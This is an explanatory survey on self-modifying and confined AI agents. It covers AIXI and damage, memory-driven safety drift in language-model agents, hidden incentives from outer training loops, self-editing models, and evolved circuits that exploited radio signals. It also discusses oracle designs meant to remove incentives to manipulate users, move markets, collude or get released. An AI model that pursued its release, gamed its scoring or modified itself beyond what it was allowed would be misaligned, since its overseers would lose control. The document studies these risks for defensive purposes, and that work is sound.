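Discounting makes distant losses count for little. A loss of δ that begins at step *t* counts for only γ^(*t*−1)δ at the first step, so even a catastrophic loss stays within the ε allowed to an ε-optimiser if it comes late enough. Take a machine with two buttons, where one gives a reward of 1 per step and the other gives nothing. With γ = 0.9, the best policy has a value of 10. Suppose an agent presses the rewarding button for 44 steps and then installs a policy that always presses the other one. From then on it loses the full 10, but at the first step that loss counts for only 10 × 0.9⁴⁴, or about 0.097, so the agent is still a 0.1-optimiser, within 1% of the optimal value.

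An agent that could not modify itself would have to stay within ε at every step, so it could not hide a late failure in this way. A self-modifying agent has to stay within ε when it chooses its successor, but the definition does not require the successor to do the same. The decline can also be gradual, with each version choosing a slightly worse one. In the two-button example, the bound starts at 0.1, rises to about 1 after 22 steps and reaches its maximum of 10 after 44. A more patient agent deteriorates more slowly. With γ = 0.99 and an initial error of 1% of the maximum, the bound takes about 458 steps to reach the maximum.

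Other errors do less damage when the agent plans perfectly. Tětek and colleagues considered perfect planners with a slightly wrong goal, slightly wrong beliefs about the environment, or too low a discount factor. If the goal is off by at most 0.01 per step and γ is 0.9, the loss is at most 2 × 0.01/(1 − 0.9) = 0.2. If the agent's probabilities for the next observation are off by at most 0.01, the loss is at most about 1.7. These losses don't grow with time, because the agent optimises its slightly wrong target perfectly and rejects any successor that would do worse by that target. If the agent also makes even small planning errors, the exponential term returns.

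The result about wrong beliefs in Tětek and colleagues' 2020 paper covers agents that may misjudge how the environment will respond but always know which policy each action installs. It does not cover the ignorant agent of the previous sections, whose model omits that information, and the paper gives no bound on the damage such an agent could do.

The exponential bound is a worst case, and Tětek and colleagues do not claim that typical agents would deteriorate this badly. They assume that errors have a fixed maximum size instead of varying at random, that agents can make any modification at any time, and that no one can correct them. They also point out that the late losses would not matter to someone who cared as little about the future as the discount factor implies. But designers more often discount because planning far ahead takes too much computation, and then the losses do matter. The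 survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) treats the 2016 and 2020 results as conditional on their assumptions, and warns that a limit engineers have verified for one version of a system may fail after a revision.

A designer might also permit some modifications and exclude the rest. Learning theory can guarantee that, given enough examples, whatever their source, a system will probably predict nearly as well as the best predictor available to it. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) proves that self-modification preserves such guarantees if and only if all the predictors the system could ever reach by modifying itself form a collection of bounded capacity, where capacity measures how varied the patterns are that the collection can fit. A designer would therefore have to check everything the agent could reach through a chain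 of modifications, just as they would have to check sequences of individually harmless actions. The guarantees concern predictive accuracy, so an agent could satisfy them and still adopt a different goal.

### Can AIXI learn that it can be damaged?

AIXI, the idealised planner from the first section, plans as if nothing could overwrite its policy. Everitt and colleagues note that agents built on this separation of agent and world are typically ignorant in their sense. AIXI is therefore a test of whether an agent can make up for the omission by learning. The usual example is whether AIXI, if it ran on a real computer, would drop an anvil on that computer to see what happened.

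Nate Soares described a game in which AIXI cannot modify itself and loses money as a result. Two robots share a small grid world for five steps. The first carries goods worth $1 and the second carries goods worth $100. The second robot will trade only if it reads the first robot's memory and finds a short program there that commits the first to handing over its goods. A simple hand-written program can win by overwriting itself with the commitment, waiting a step and then continuing. AIXI*tl*, a cut-down version of AIXI that a computer could in principle run, can never win, however long it trains, because it controls only the contents of one output register and the commitment has to appear in other registers.

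One critic of this argument suggested having AIXI*tl* output a complete program, which the robot would run for a while before reloading AIXI*tl* from a backup. AIXI*tl* would be the same algorithm, but it would now also control the robot's program. It would have no information that the backup contained AIXI*tl*, and no particular reason to protect the backup. Soares had considered connecting the output directly to the program and objected that the modified system would no longer be AIXI*tl*, so the known results about AIXI*tl* would not apply to it.

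In *The Problem with AIXI*, Rob Bensinger argues that AIXI could not discover from experience that it depends on hardware. He presents the argument as a dialogue with Xia, a fictional defender of AIXI. Xia first suggests a sensor that scans AIXI's own transistors, so that AIXI can learn how its body works. Bensinger replies that AIXI could predict the sensor's readings perfectly and still assume that its next action will follow from its complete, undamaged memories, because its defining equation builds in that assumption.

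Xia then suggests that people train AIXI by lowering its reward a little whenever it lifts the anvil or walks towards a cliff, since AIXI is extremely good at generalising from such patterns. Rob B replies that AIXI would learn what its trainers consider dangerous, which may not include unfamiliar threats. It might also notice that the penalties come from people near a button and test whether the penalties stop when no one is there. Rob B adds that a small penalty near the edge does not rule out a large reward at the bottom of the cliff, which a good statistician might think worth investigating.

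Xia's last proposal is to add a special symbol for death. Once a program outputs this symbol, it outputs nothing else. But AIXI favours shorter programs, and it has seen only ordinary inputs so far. A program that reproduces those inputs and then switches permanently to the death symbol will be longer than some program that reproduces them and continues as usual. Rob B concludes that AIXI would never strongly expect to die.

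Other critics answer that AIXI does not need a concept of death. The environments it considers include some in which, after a certain event, its outputs stop having an effect and another process controls the robot. If a self-modification replaces AIXI with another program, such an environment gives the right predictions about what the robot does next. But AIXI receives evidence for that environment only after the modification, when it may be too late. These critics suggest built-in caution, or a guardian who protects the system until it has learned enough. Rob B accepts in the discussion that his criticism would be badly wrong if AIXI could start without an idea of death and later arrive at one.

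Hutter has maintained that AIXI would not drop the anvil, since people long believed in immaterial souls and still mostly avoided such accidents. But people also feel pain, and those who cannot feel it do injure themselves. Hutter's position can be made more precise with a modified AIXI that, at each step, works out what it would have done at every earlier step and compares this with what it sees its body do. If engineers interfere slightly with its circuits and its arm makes a movement it would not have chosen, the mismatch is evidence about the outside world. The modified AIXI can learn that certain physical events corrupt its actions, and infer that a falling anvil would do so permanently.

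The mathematical basis for this repair is that when something alters the modified AIXI's actions, it does exactly as well as an ordinary AIXI would in a world where such alterations are part of the environment. The repair still requires that AIXI see its own actions, that engineers demonstrate the interference without doing harm, and that the computer run a very good approximation of AIXI. Even then, AIXI never represents its choices as the product of a brain.

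*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) shows a more basic way that learning can fail. AIXI does not explore enough and never loses the bias of its initial weights, which for some initial weights leads to serious malfunctions. The paper mentions extra exploration as a remedy, but with anvils this is dangerous because a single experiment may end the agent's ability to learn.

The defenders seem to be right that AIXI can represent a loss of control and, given careful demonstrations, can learn to avoid it. But a designer would want much more than this, because AIXI would depend on people to show it each type of damage, or something similar, before it encountered the real thing. The effects of improvements are even harder to predict, because an agent cannot work out in advance what a much more capable version of itself would do, though it can predict roughly what it would lose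 by having less computing power.

### Putting the agent's actions into its own predictions

The most direct way to remove AIXI's blind spot is to have it predict its own actions too. Wyeth and Hutter analyse such an agent, which they call joint AIXI. It uses a single weighted mixture of programs to predict the whole history of actions and observations, so the same laws can explain both.

They found that many writers had assumed this approach fails, but no one seemed to have analysed it in detail. They prove one failure in a very simple environment, where each observation is a copy of the agent's last action. There is an infinite sequence of actions for which joint AIXI never becomes reliably confident of this rule. As the history grows, the probability it gives to the whole sequence of correct observations falls to zero. Under the same conditions, ordinary AIXI's probability for the correct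 observations stays above some fixed positive number.

No program could generate the sequence of actions that causes this failure, and joint AIXI might never choose it. The failure also depends on the mixture's probabilities being able to add up to less than 1. If they are rescaled to add up to 1, joint AIXI eventually learns any deterministic environment, whatever actions it takes. Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether this also holds for environments that involve chance. Their results therefore do not settle whether joint AIXI fails in practice, as is commonly claimed.

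Wyeth and Hutter think more highly of another variant, reflective AIXI, which considers environments that can contain agents as powerful as itself. It does this with a reflective oracle, a mathematical device that answers questions about programs that themselves use the oracle. The world it faces is therefore no longer outside the set of environments it considers. But reflective AIXI still has unlimited computing power, and Wyeth and Hutter say it is unclear how it would treat improvements to itself.

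### Agents without a boundary

All the models so far include some part of the agent that the environment cannot change. Even in the 2016 model, the environment never changes the agent's program, and the agent can modify itself only through a special kind of action. *Embedded Agency* points out that an agent inside its environment can improve itself simply because it is there, and so risks changing its original goals in undesirable ways. Tětek and colleagues add that without a clear boundary between agent and environment, it may be impossible to define which events count as self-modification.

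Orseau and Ring's *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* removes the boundary between agent and environment in two stages. In the first, the environment stores the agent's program and memory. At each step the agent proposes its next policy, and the environment returns the policy that will run, which may be different. Separate actions and observations become unnecessary, because the environment can read whatever it needs from the agent's memory and write its response there.

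If environments can read an agent's program, then for every reinforcement-learning agent there is an environment that always gives it a reward of 0 and always gives every other agent a reward of 1. No agent can therefore be guaranteed to do as well in the long run as every other agent in all environments. Ordinary theories of learning aim for this kind of guarantee.

In the second stage, the environment also runs the agent's computations. The agent can no longer use more time or memory than its world provides, and its computing hardware is one more thing that it might alter. The value of a history of agent states π₁, π₂ and so on becomes

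*V*(π₁…πₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(πₜ | π₁…πₜ₋₁) [γₜ *u*(π₁…πₜ) + *V*(π₁…πₜ)],

where the sum runs over possible next states, ρ gives their probabilities, *u* is the utility function and γₜ is the weight of step *t*. The equation has no term for an action. The designer chooses only the initial program π₁, up to some maximum length, and the environment's laws determine everything afterwards.

Orseau and Ring illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a fixed rule about their neighbours. The agent starts as a square of cells and scores 1 for each step on which a pattern inside it, its "heart", remains intact. Moving patterns from elsewhere on the grid can destroy the heart, so the best initial square is one that goes on to avoid or repel them. The heart may drift, and the line between the agent and the rest of the grid may soon blur or disappear. The utility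 function need not be stored anywhere in the square, so there may be no goal inside the agent to protect.

In a world like this, a designer can't leave self-modification out of the action space because there is no action space, and any event on the grid may change the agent. The model covers every problem that comes from being part of the world, but Wyeth and Hutter doubt that it is a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little. It gives no method for finding a good initial program and doesn't show which restrictions on the world would keep the agent intact.

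Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) identify one such restriction in *The World Is Bigger!*. They start from a similar world, in which each part changes according to its immediate surroundings, and ask when a machine inside it has a real interface. If, for some *k*, the machine's input cells are exactly the cells outside its internal memory that can affect that memory over the next *k* steps, the machine behaves like an ordinary agent exchanging actions and observations with a separate environment. Its outputs can then affect its memory only through what it later receives as input.

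This condition describes how the world works, so relabelling parts of the machine cannot satisfy it. In the Game of Life, a cell's next state depends on the 8 cells around it, and its state after two steps depends on the surrounding 24. A memory of 10 × 10 cells therefore depends on 44 outside cells over one step and 96 over two. If any of these cells is not an input, something other than the agent's observations can alter its memory. The room heater would meet the condition only if nothing outside it except the thermometer reading could affect its stored numbers between decisions. A network port that accepts software updates would violate the condition, even if the design document never mentions the port.

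## Can an agent change itself through memory, training or hardware?

A machine whose memory changes only through its inputs can still change its own later behaviour, even without an explicit action for modifying itself, because its outputs affect its later inputs. A language model can write notes that it will later read, a recommender system can influence the clicks it will next learn from, and a circuit tuned by trial and error can come to depend on the equipment around it. Designers have to block each of these routes differently.

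### Notes that an agent reads later

A language model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it, but its output also depends on all the text it receives. Suppose an AI office assistant writes "this client prefers short emails" to a file, and its software adds the file to its input the next day. The assistant then writes shorter emails, even though it used only the ordinary actions of writing and reading a file.

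Whether this counts as a change of policy depends on which function we call the policy. The function from complete inputs to outputs is the same on both days, but the function from a client's request to an email is different. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) classifies agents by what changes in practice, calling an agent self-evolving if its own activity updates something it will reuse, such as weights, memory entries or tools, and so changes what it does later.

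The issue doesn't arise for AIXI, because it has a perfect record of its past that nothing can alter. *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) drops that assumption. In its model, the agent's program is fixed, but its memory is part of the environment. At each step the environment returns a complete history, which may be false, and the agent treats it as its past. The agent can control its memory only through the environment, so any action that affects the environment may also affect what the agent later thinks happened.

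An agent can sometimes detect a false history, because the history may contain an action the agent would never have taken. But an environment can avoid detection this way and still keep altering the agent's memory indefinitely. For example, it can let the agent act for ten steps, delete the last five, and change the final observation that remains. The agent chose every remaining action based on the evidence it had at the time, so none of them reveals the change.

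A reliable clock would reveal the missing steps but not a false history of the right length, which an environment can write if it can predict what the agent would have done. Orseau and Ring argue, without full proofs, that an environment could deceive a reward-maximising agent this way without limit, but could deceive a knowledge-seeking agent only finitely many times because it could not keep predicting that agent's choices.

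They also prove that an agent with an alterable memory may need to act at random. Suppose an agent has two actions, and the environment resets the agent's memory to the same state after every failure and gives a reward only when the agent departs from the action it first took in that state. A deterministic agent always does the same thing in the same state, so it never gets a reward, while an agent that chooses by tossing a coin succeeds half the time.

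### Memories of harmless tasks

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, measured how memory affects the safety of real language-model agents. Their software turned each completed task into a short record and stored it. For a new task *x*, it retrieved the three most relevant records *M*(*x*) and put them in the model's input, so the output was

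*y* = π_θ([*x*; *M*(*x*)]),

where θ stands for the weights, which never changed. All the stored tasks were harmless. The researchers then gave the agents harmful instructions and measured how often they carried them out.

This rate rose for all seven models on all three benchmarks. On one that uses a web browser, it rose from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. On a set of household tasks, it rose from 21.2% to 29.0% for GPT-4o and from 30.1% to 39.0% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. In a second version of the experiment, where the agents kept adding records as they worked, the rate rose early and did not return to its original level for any model.

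Long inputs can change how a model behaves, so Zhao and colleagues ran a control that replaced the records with extra system instructions of the same length. GPT-4o's rate on the browser benchmark was 51% with records collected during use and 38% with the longer instructions. The content of the records therefore seems to cause most of the increase.

The likely reason is that a record of a completed task shows how to do something but never when to decline. Zhao and colleagues examined the cases in which memory had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. In most of GPT-4o's browser cases, the records had supplied either a routine procedure or a step that was originally harmless but dangerous in the new setting. On the household tasks, however, in 26.5% of GPT-4o's cases and 38.9% of Claude's, the records had mainly helped the agent format its output correctly, so an action that used to fail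 now worked. Part of the increase on household tasks therefore reflects greater competence rather than greater willingness to comply.

The drift was a by-product of ordinary work. Nobody attacked these agents, and the experiment gives no sign that they stored records to change themselves. Misleading material can make such drift worse. *MemEvoBench* (2026), a benchmark that adds false memories, unreliable tool results and biased feedback, found substantial losses of safety and reported that defences written into the prompt were not enough.

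The surest way to prevent an agent from changing itself through memory is to erase its memory after each task, or to let it read only notes that people have written. Both remove most of the benefit of memory. A milder option is to test each entry before storing it. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) describes a system that treats a proposed entry as a hypothesis, looks for cases in which it fails, and then stores, refines or rejects it. The paper reports that this system performs better and has fewer harmful entries than systems without the check. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) recommends separating the control of memory from the process that updates it, because errors accumulate as memory grows.

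Testing memory entries one at a time can miss harm that comes from combining them, just as approving actions one at a time can. Zhao and colleagues found that retrieving more records made GPT-4o less safe, even though each record was harmless. Including records of refusals reduced the number of harmful actions but made the agents refuse harmless requests too.

Erasing a notes file does not erase what the agent has written elsewhere. An agent that can edit a web page today and read it tomorrow still has a memory. Even a room heater that stores no numbers can warm the room now and respond to the higher reading ten minutes later, so the room carries information from one decision to the next. To remove this kind of memory completely, a designer would have to stop the agent from observing anything that its earlier outputs affected.

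### Why learning is not formally self-modification

Training changes the weights, but it is not self-modification in the formal model of the previous section, where a single policy specifies an action for every history. Suppose the room heater learns when to switch on. Its threshold starts at 20 degrees, falls by half a degree after any reading above 21, and rises by half a degree after any reading below 19. We can calculate the current threshold, and then the next action, from any history of readings, so learning changes the threshold but not the policy.

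The heater's outputs still influence which threshold it ends up with. Heating the room produces warmer readings, which lower the threshold. A heater that began with a different threshold might produce different readings and settle at a different final value. So an agent's outputs can shape every later update even when the formal result that it "cannot modify itself" holds.

For safety, it matters whether training favours some outputs because of the updates or inputs they lead to. A recommender system scored on how well it predicts users' clicks can improve its score by predicting more accurately, or by driving away users whose clicks are hard to predict. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied when a learner will use the second method. Auto-induced distributional shift is their name for a change in a learner's inputs caused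 by its own behaviour.

An incentive for such a shift exists whenever the shift would improve the learner's score. Krueger and colleagues call the incentive hidden if the learner would not pick up the behaviour more often than by chance, even with unlimited capacity and experience. Many systems depend on incentives staying hidden, and their designers may not know which part of the training procedure hides them.

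### What an outer training loop reveals

Krueger and colleagues built two simple tests in which a learner can gain by shifting its own inputs, though it is not supposed to. In the first, it predicts two random numbers, each zero on average, and its penalty is the squared error. The best prediction for both is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other will be exactly zero at the next step. Predicting just over 0.5 therefore adds about 0.25 to the expected error now but makes the other number perfectly predictable at the next step.

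In the second test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous action, with these rewards:

| Previous action | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the agent's immediate reward by 0.5 and lowers its reward at the next step by 1. An agent that always cooperates averages 0, and one that always defects averages −0.5. The experimenters set the discount factor to zero, so the agent should consider only its immediate reward and defect. Cooperation counts as a failure because it means the agent is giving up immediate reward to improve its own future inputs.

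Learners trained with ordinary gradient descent almost never failed either test. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called population-based training, which trains many learners side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, then randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. Each learner was still trained only on its immediate error or reward, but with large populations and short intervals, learners often failed both tests.

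One explanation is that the outer loop works on a longer timescale than the learners. It compares them after several steps, by which time their earlier actions have begun to bring rewards. To check this, Krueger and colleagues tried a different outer loop, which adjusted the learners to maximise their total reward over an interval. The agents again learned to cooperate, but only when the interval was longer than one step.

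Population-based training caused cooperation even with one-step intervals, so timescale can't be the whole explanation. Krueger and colleagues suggest that the outer loop also responds to a correlation between an agent's current and previous actions. An agent that cooperates now probably cooperated at the previous step too, and so receives 0, while an agent that has been defecting for a while receives −0.5. Steady cooperators therefore score higher even when the outer loop compares only single rewards.

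Q-learning can make the same mistake without an outer loop. With a discount factor of zero, it estimates the average immediate reward for each action. If each action were equally likely to follow cooperation or defection, the averages would be 0 for defecting and −0.5 for cooperating. But an agent that seldom changes its action usually gets −0.5 when it defects and 0 when it cooperates. In 10 of 30 runs, the agent kept cooperating most of the time. This happened only from a specially chosen starting point, and without it the agent always learned to defect.

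The proposed remedy, context swapping, trains several learners in parallel, each in its own copy of the environment, and swaps them between copies at every step. An agent that cooperates then leaves the benefit to the next agent in that copy, so cooperating no longer improves its score relative to the others. In both tests, swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of ordinary training, although cooperation still reached about 20% in a population of ten with one-step intervals. Swapping also prevented the failures in Q-learning.

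Context swapping did not work in a more realistic simulation, a news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing users an article increases their interest in that type of article, and users who dislike what they see visit less often, so some shift is built in. Population-based training, with 20 learners compared every ten steps, made the recommender accurate sooner. It also changed users' interests more and faster, and changed the mix of users faster. After a few hundred steps, typically only one type of user was left.

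At the same level of accuracy, the outer loop caused more shift than ordinary training when accuracy was above 60%, and less when it was below. Context swapping had no significant effect on the shift. Krueger and colleagues think it is unsuitable here because the copies diverge, so behaviour that suits one set of users is wrong for the next.

These are toy environments, and their designers deliberately made the shift possible. They do show that adding an outer loop can bring out behaviour that the inner learner's objective does not reward. A company that tries several recommenders on its users and keeps whichever gets the most clicks is running an outer loop by hand, even if each recommender was built to ignore the future.

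A developer can prevent an agent from influencing its own training by fixing the data before training starts and freezing the weights afterwards, as Byrnes proposed for his question-answerer. Retraining on deployment data, including user feedback, makes that influence possible again. So does collecting new training text from the web if an earlier version's outputs have been published there. If a system must learn from live data, the developer can at least avoid selecting versions by results that their own outputs may have influenced. Even then, a learner with no incentive to shift its inputs may do so by accident, as Krueger and colleagues caution.

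### Systems that write their own updates

In some recent systems, an agent changes itself through an explicit action. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari et al., 2025) introduces SEAL, a language model that writes its own training data. Given a passage, SEAL writes a "self-edit", such as a list of the passage's implications. A standard algorithm then fine-tunes the model on the self-edit, and the updated model answers questions about the passage without seeing it. Its accuracy determines the reward for the self-edit, and further training makes the model more likely to write edits like the successful ones.

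Zweiger and colleagues point out that the reward depends on the model's current weights as well as the passage. The weights are therefore part of the environment's state, although the model does not observe them. In this respect SEAL resembles the agents in Orseau and Ring's model, whose outputs affect their own workings through the outside world.

A model with seven billion parameters answered 32.7% of questions about a passage correctly before any update and 33.5% after fine-tuning on the passage. Adding implications that the model wrote raised this to 39.7%, and training it to write better ones raised it to 47.0%, compared with 46.3% for implications written by the much larger GPT-4.1. In a second experiment, a smaller model chose how to vary the examples in a visual puzzle and which training settings to use. Its success rate rose from 20% to 72.5%, but on only eight puzzles, which Zweiger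 and colleagues had selected because a good choice of settings could solve them. When they updated a model on many passages in a row, it gradually did worse on the earlier ones.

SEAL kept the fine-tuning algorithm and the scoring outside the model's control. A follow-up, *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), notes that a self-edit could in principle be any program, but it also limits self-edits to training data and settings. In later work, *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) let a model write new values directly into its weights. At each turn, the model could run code on the weights, compare edited and unedited versions on practice problems, or read its own internal activations. The software blocked gradients and optimisers.

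The largest model tested, with 27 billion parameters, raised its accuracy on 490 unseen problems from 57.2% to 63.8% in its best session. Some of the gain may come from repairing a fault, since the original model sometimes repeated a sentence until it ran out of space and the edited one did this less. The 27-billion-parameter model withdrew its edit in five of the first eight sessions that included a final check on reserved problems. Smaller models did badly, and one with nine billion parameters submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. In *Recursive Self-Editing* (2026), an edit that passes a hidden test becomes part of the model, and the edited model then writes the next edit.

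An agent can also rewrite the program around a language model. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that edits its own code. It is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes itself only after proving that the change is beneficial. Zhang and colleagues replaced the proof with tests. In each round, an agent from an archive reads the logs of its past attempts, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. The new version joins the archive if it can still edit code. Agents with higher test scores and fewer descendants are more likely to be chosen to produce new versions.

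After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a set of software problems, compared with 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, which uses several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had given themselves better editing tools and learned to make several attempts and choose among them. These changes also helped when Zhang and colleagues substituted a different language model. A version in which the first agent made all the modifications soon stopped improving.

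The language model's weights stayed fixed, and the agents could not change the archive or the rule for choosing parents. *Hyperagents* (2026) removes part of this limit by making the procedure for generating modifications editable too. Another successor, Live-SWE-Agent, changes its own tools while working on a task, according to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026).

A designer can log, test or withdraw an explicit action much more easily than an agent's influence on future data. But the first Darwin Gödel Machine agent had only a command line and a file editor, the same tools it used for other people's code. Its edits counted as self-modification because the files it changed were part of its own program. Any coding agent with permission to write to its own program can do the same, even if self-modification isn't on its list of actions. Designers can therefore close this route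 by restricting file permissions.

### Circuits that picked up a radio signal

The hardware route does not depend on files or data. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an automated search for an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The search used a board with ten transistors and a grid of programmable switches. A computer set the switches, measured the real circuit's output, and combined and altered the best settings to produce new ones.

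For output frequencies above 60 Hz, the score was

*a* + *k* (*f*_min / *f*_max)(*f*_target − |*f*_target − *f*|),

where *a* is the strength of the signal, *k* is a constant and *f* is the average frequency. The ratio of the lowest to the highest measured frequency rewards a steady signal, and the last factor rewards one close to the target of 25 kHz. Layzell included *a* because ten transistors almost never oscillate by chance, so the search needed some reward for producing any signal, even noise. At or below 60 Hz a circuit scored only *a*, which prevented the 50 Hz hum of the mains supply from passing as oscillation.

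Ten of the 20 runs produced oscillators within 1% of the target. Some other circuits scored well but turned out not to oscillate stably. They were using the circuit board's metal tracks as an aerial and amplifying radio signals from nearby computers. Those signals were steady enough during the two milliseconds of measurement to earn a high score. The score didn't depend on where the signal came from, so a circuit could score well without generating the signal itself.

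The stated interface of these circuits had an output and no input, but the physical circuits had acquired a sensor. Others worked only while connected to an oscilloscope, which gave them a path to zero volts, and some oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. Selection on physical performance keeps any effect that raises the score, including those no one listed, so it would also keep the pointless calculation that warms the room heater's thermometer.

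The search rewired the circuits from outside, but an older device that Bird and Layzell discuss comes closer to changing its own hardware. In 1958 Gordon Pask put electrodes in a dish of iron salt solution and passed a limited current through it. Iron threads grew where the current flowed and dissolved where it did not, so the device's activity altered the paths of its later activity. Pask rewarded useful behaviour with more current. In about half a day, one device grew a structure that could distinguish a 50 Hz tone from a 100 Hz tone, although he had not built in a sound sensor.

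Bird and Layzell argue that new sensors can arise in this way only if the device is in the physical world, its parts have no fixed roles, and those parts respond to many kinds of stimulus, so removing any of these conditions would prevent it. A search in simulation can use only the effects that the programmer included. However, the simulator may omit something important. Simulated copies of the evolved oscillators did not oscillate, even with all the expected stray capacitance added. Simulation also protects only the selection that happens inside it, so further training on the physical machine would make new sensors possible again.

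Ordinary digital chips remove the second condition, because their designers make each element settle quickly at high or low and fix its role in advance. A program on such a chip can use far fewer physical effects than ten bare transistors can, though heat and timing are still available. Shielding addresses the third condition, but the soldering iron affected the oscillators despite good power supplies and extensive mains filtering.

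Varying the test conditions is a further safeguard. A circuit that depends on one laboratory's computers will lose its advantage if the search also tests it in other rooms. This would not remove an advantage that came from an effect present in all the rooms.

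## Can an AI be confined so that influencing the outside world gains it nothing?

Shielding, output filters and fixed training data each close a route by which an agent could affect the world or itself. A designer can also leave a route open and arrange the reward so that the agent gains nothing by using it. A narrow output limits what an agent can bring about, but the agent's incentives depend on which effects of its output can change its reward, and even a single bit of output can have such effects.

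Suppose an oracle may answer only "yes" or "no" when asked whether a bank will fail this week, and receives a reward of 1 if it is right. If it answers "no", the bank fails with probability 20%. If it answers "yes", customers rush to withdraw their money and the probability rises to 90%. Answering "no" earns 0.8 on average and answering "yes" earns 0.9, so an oracle that maximises its reward will start a run on the bank. An oracle that wrote a thousand pages about the bank would have no reason to start a run if its reward were final before anyone read them.

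### Rewarding an oracle only for answers that nobody reads

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) starts from a deliberately pessimistic model. The oracle's box has no leaks, but at least one possible answer would lead people to release the oracle, and release brings the highest possible reward. A capable oracle would give that answer. Switching the oracle off before anyone reads its answer would remove this incentive, but it would also remove any reason to answer usefully.

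Their counterfactual oracle keeps a reason to be accurate. With a small probability, an event *E*, called an erasure, hides the answer from everyone. An automatic system then waits to see what happens in the world, compares it with the answer and pays a reward. If there is no erasure, the oracle receives 0 and its episode ends, and only then do people read the answer. The reward is

*R* = *I*_E *S*(*F*, *o*),

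where *I*_E is 1 if an erasure occurred and 0 otherwise, *F* is the quantity in question and *o* is the answer. *S* is a proper scoring rule, which means that the expected score is highest when the answer equals the expected value of *F*. One such rule is −(*F* − *o*)². Nobody reads the answer in an erasure, so the answer can't affect the *F* that determines the score. The oracle does best by giving the expected value of *F* in a world where its answer stays hidden.

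Let *F* be 1 if the bank fails and 0 if it does not. Suppose one answer in a hundred is erased, and the bank has a 20% chance of failing if nobody hears a forecast. After an erasure, the answer 0.2 has an expected score of −0.16 and the answer 1 has an expected score of −0.8. Since erasures happen 1% of the time, the expected rewards are −0.0016 and −0.008. In the other 99% of cases the reward is zero, even if the answer causes a run on the bank or persuades people to release the oracle, so the oracle answers 0.2.

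Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network in this way to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies, which ranged from 0 to 25 when no prediction was published. When people could read the prediction, a company's profit became 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the prediction. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earned 7.8 when the network predicted 6. The network's error fell to zero on erased answers but not on published ones. By the same formula, an oracle rewarded for accurate published predictions would predict 10.5 for this company, because that prediction would make the profit 10.5.

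The counterfactual oracle gains nothing by raising the company's profit, but its prediction raises that profit by 30%. People who use such an oracle still have to consider the effects of its answers once they are public.

The design also restricts which questions people can ask. The automatic system must be able to check the answer after an erasure, so a question about whether a medical treatment works is useful only if someone then tests the treatment. The oracle learns only from erased answers, so if one answer in a hundred is erased, collecting 1,000 training examples takes about 100,000 questions. However, users can put several questions into one episode and add up the scores.

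Confinement can fail if users respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question. The first oracle might anticipate this and predict a world in which people have read the second oracle's answer, which brings back the influence that the erasure was meant to exclude. Confinement also requires that the oracle be unable to manipulate the automatic checker or affect whether its answer is erased, since erased and published answers earn different rewards.

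### Choosing from a list of safe answers

The other design in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, the low-bandwidth oracle, can only choose from a list of answers that people have already judged safe. It would still have an incentive to give an answer that gets it released, but no such answer is on the list. One way to make the list is to estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only shorter ones.

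Suppose the list contains five companies and the question is which one's shares will do best next week. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the reward (|*L*| − *r*)/(|*L*| − 1), where *r* is the chosen company's eventual rank. Naming the best performer earns 1, the second best 0.75 and the worst 0. But investors hear the answer before the week begins, so the oracle may do best by naming the company whose shares would rise most because of the announcement. The oracle can therefore use the list to move a market even if every name on it is safe in the sense that it will not free the oracle.

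They therefore recommend questions whose best answer does not change when an answer is published. The bank question fails this test because the best answer is "no" if the oracle stays silent but "yes" once its answers are public.

In return, the low-bandwidth oracle can handle questions that an automatic checker could not. For example, a funder could ask which of several research projects is most promising, fund the oracle's choice along with a project picked at random, and reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out. People can use personal judgement to compare the projects, because they see the answer and decide the reward.

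A list of allowed answers that is safe to use once may be unsafe to use twice. Suppose people are confident that no 5-bit message is dangerous, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, so the answer takes 10 bits. They could ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second half. Each oracle has only 32 possible outputs, but together they can produce any of 1,024 messages that nobody has checked. If people can verify and reward the first half before asking for the second, the oracles have no opportunity to cooperate. If they can only check the whole answer, each oracle may gain by contributing half of a message that gets them both released.

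A single oracle could build up a dangerous message over several questions, even if each answer were harmless on its own. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider it crucial that the oracle have an episodic objective, so that it optimises only the reward for its next answer. Even a design that works by restricting an AI's actions therefore depends on restricting its incentives too.

### A sealed room and an episode that ends before the door opens

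*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) applies an episodic objective to a much more capable system. The system, Boxed Myopic AI, is a variant of AIXI that can hold long conversations with a person. An ordinary AIXI would have reason to take over the world if this let it control its own reward, whereas Boxed Myopic AI is meant to gain nothing from such power.

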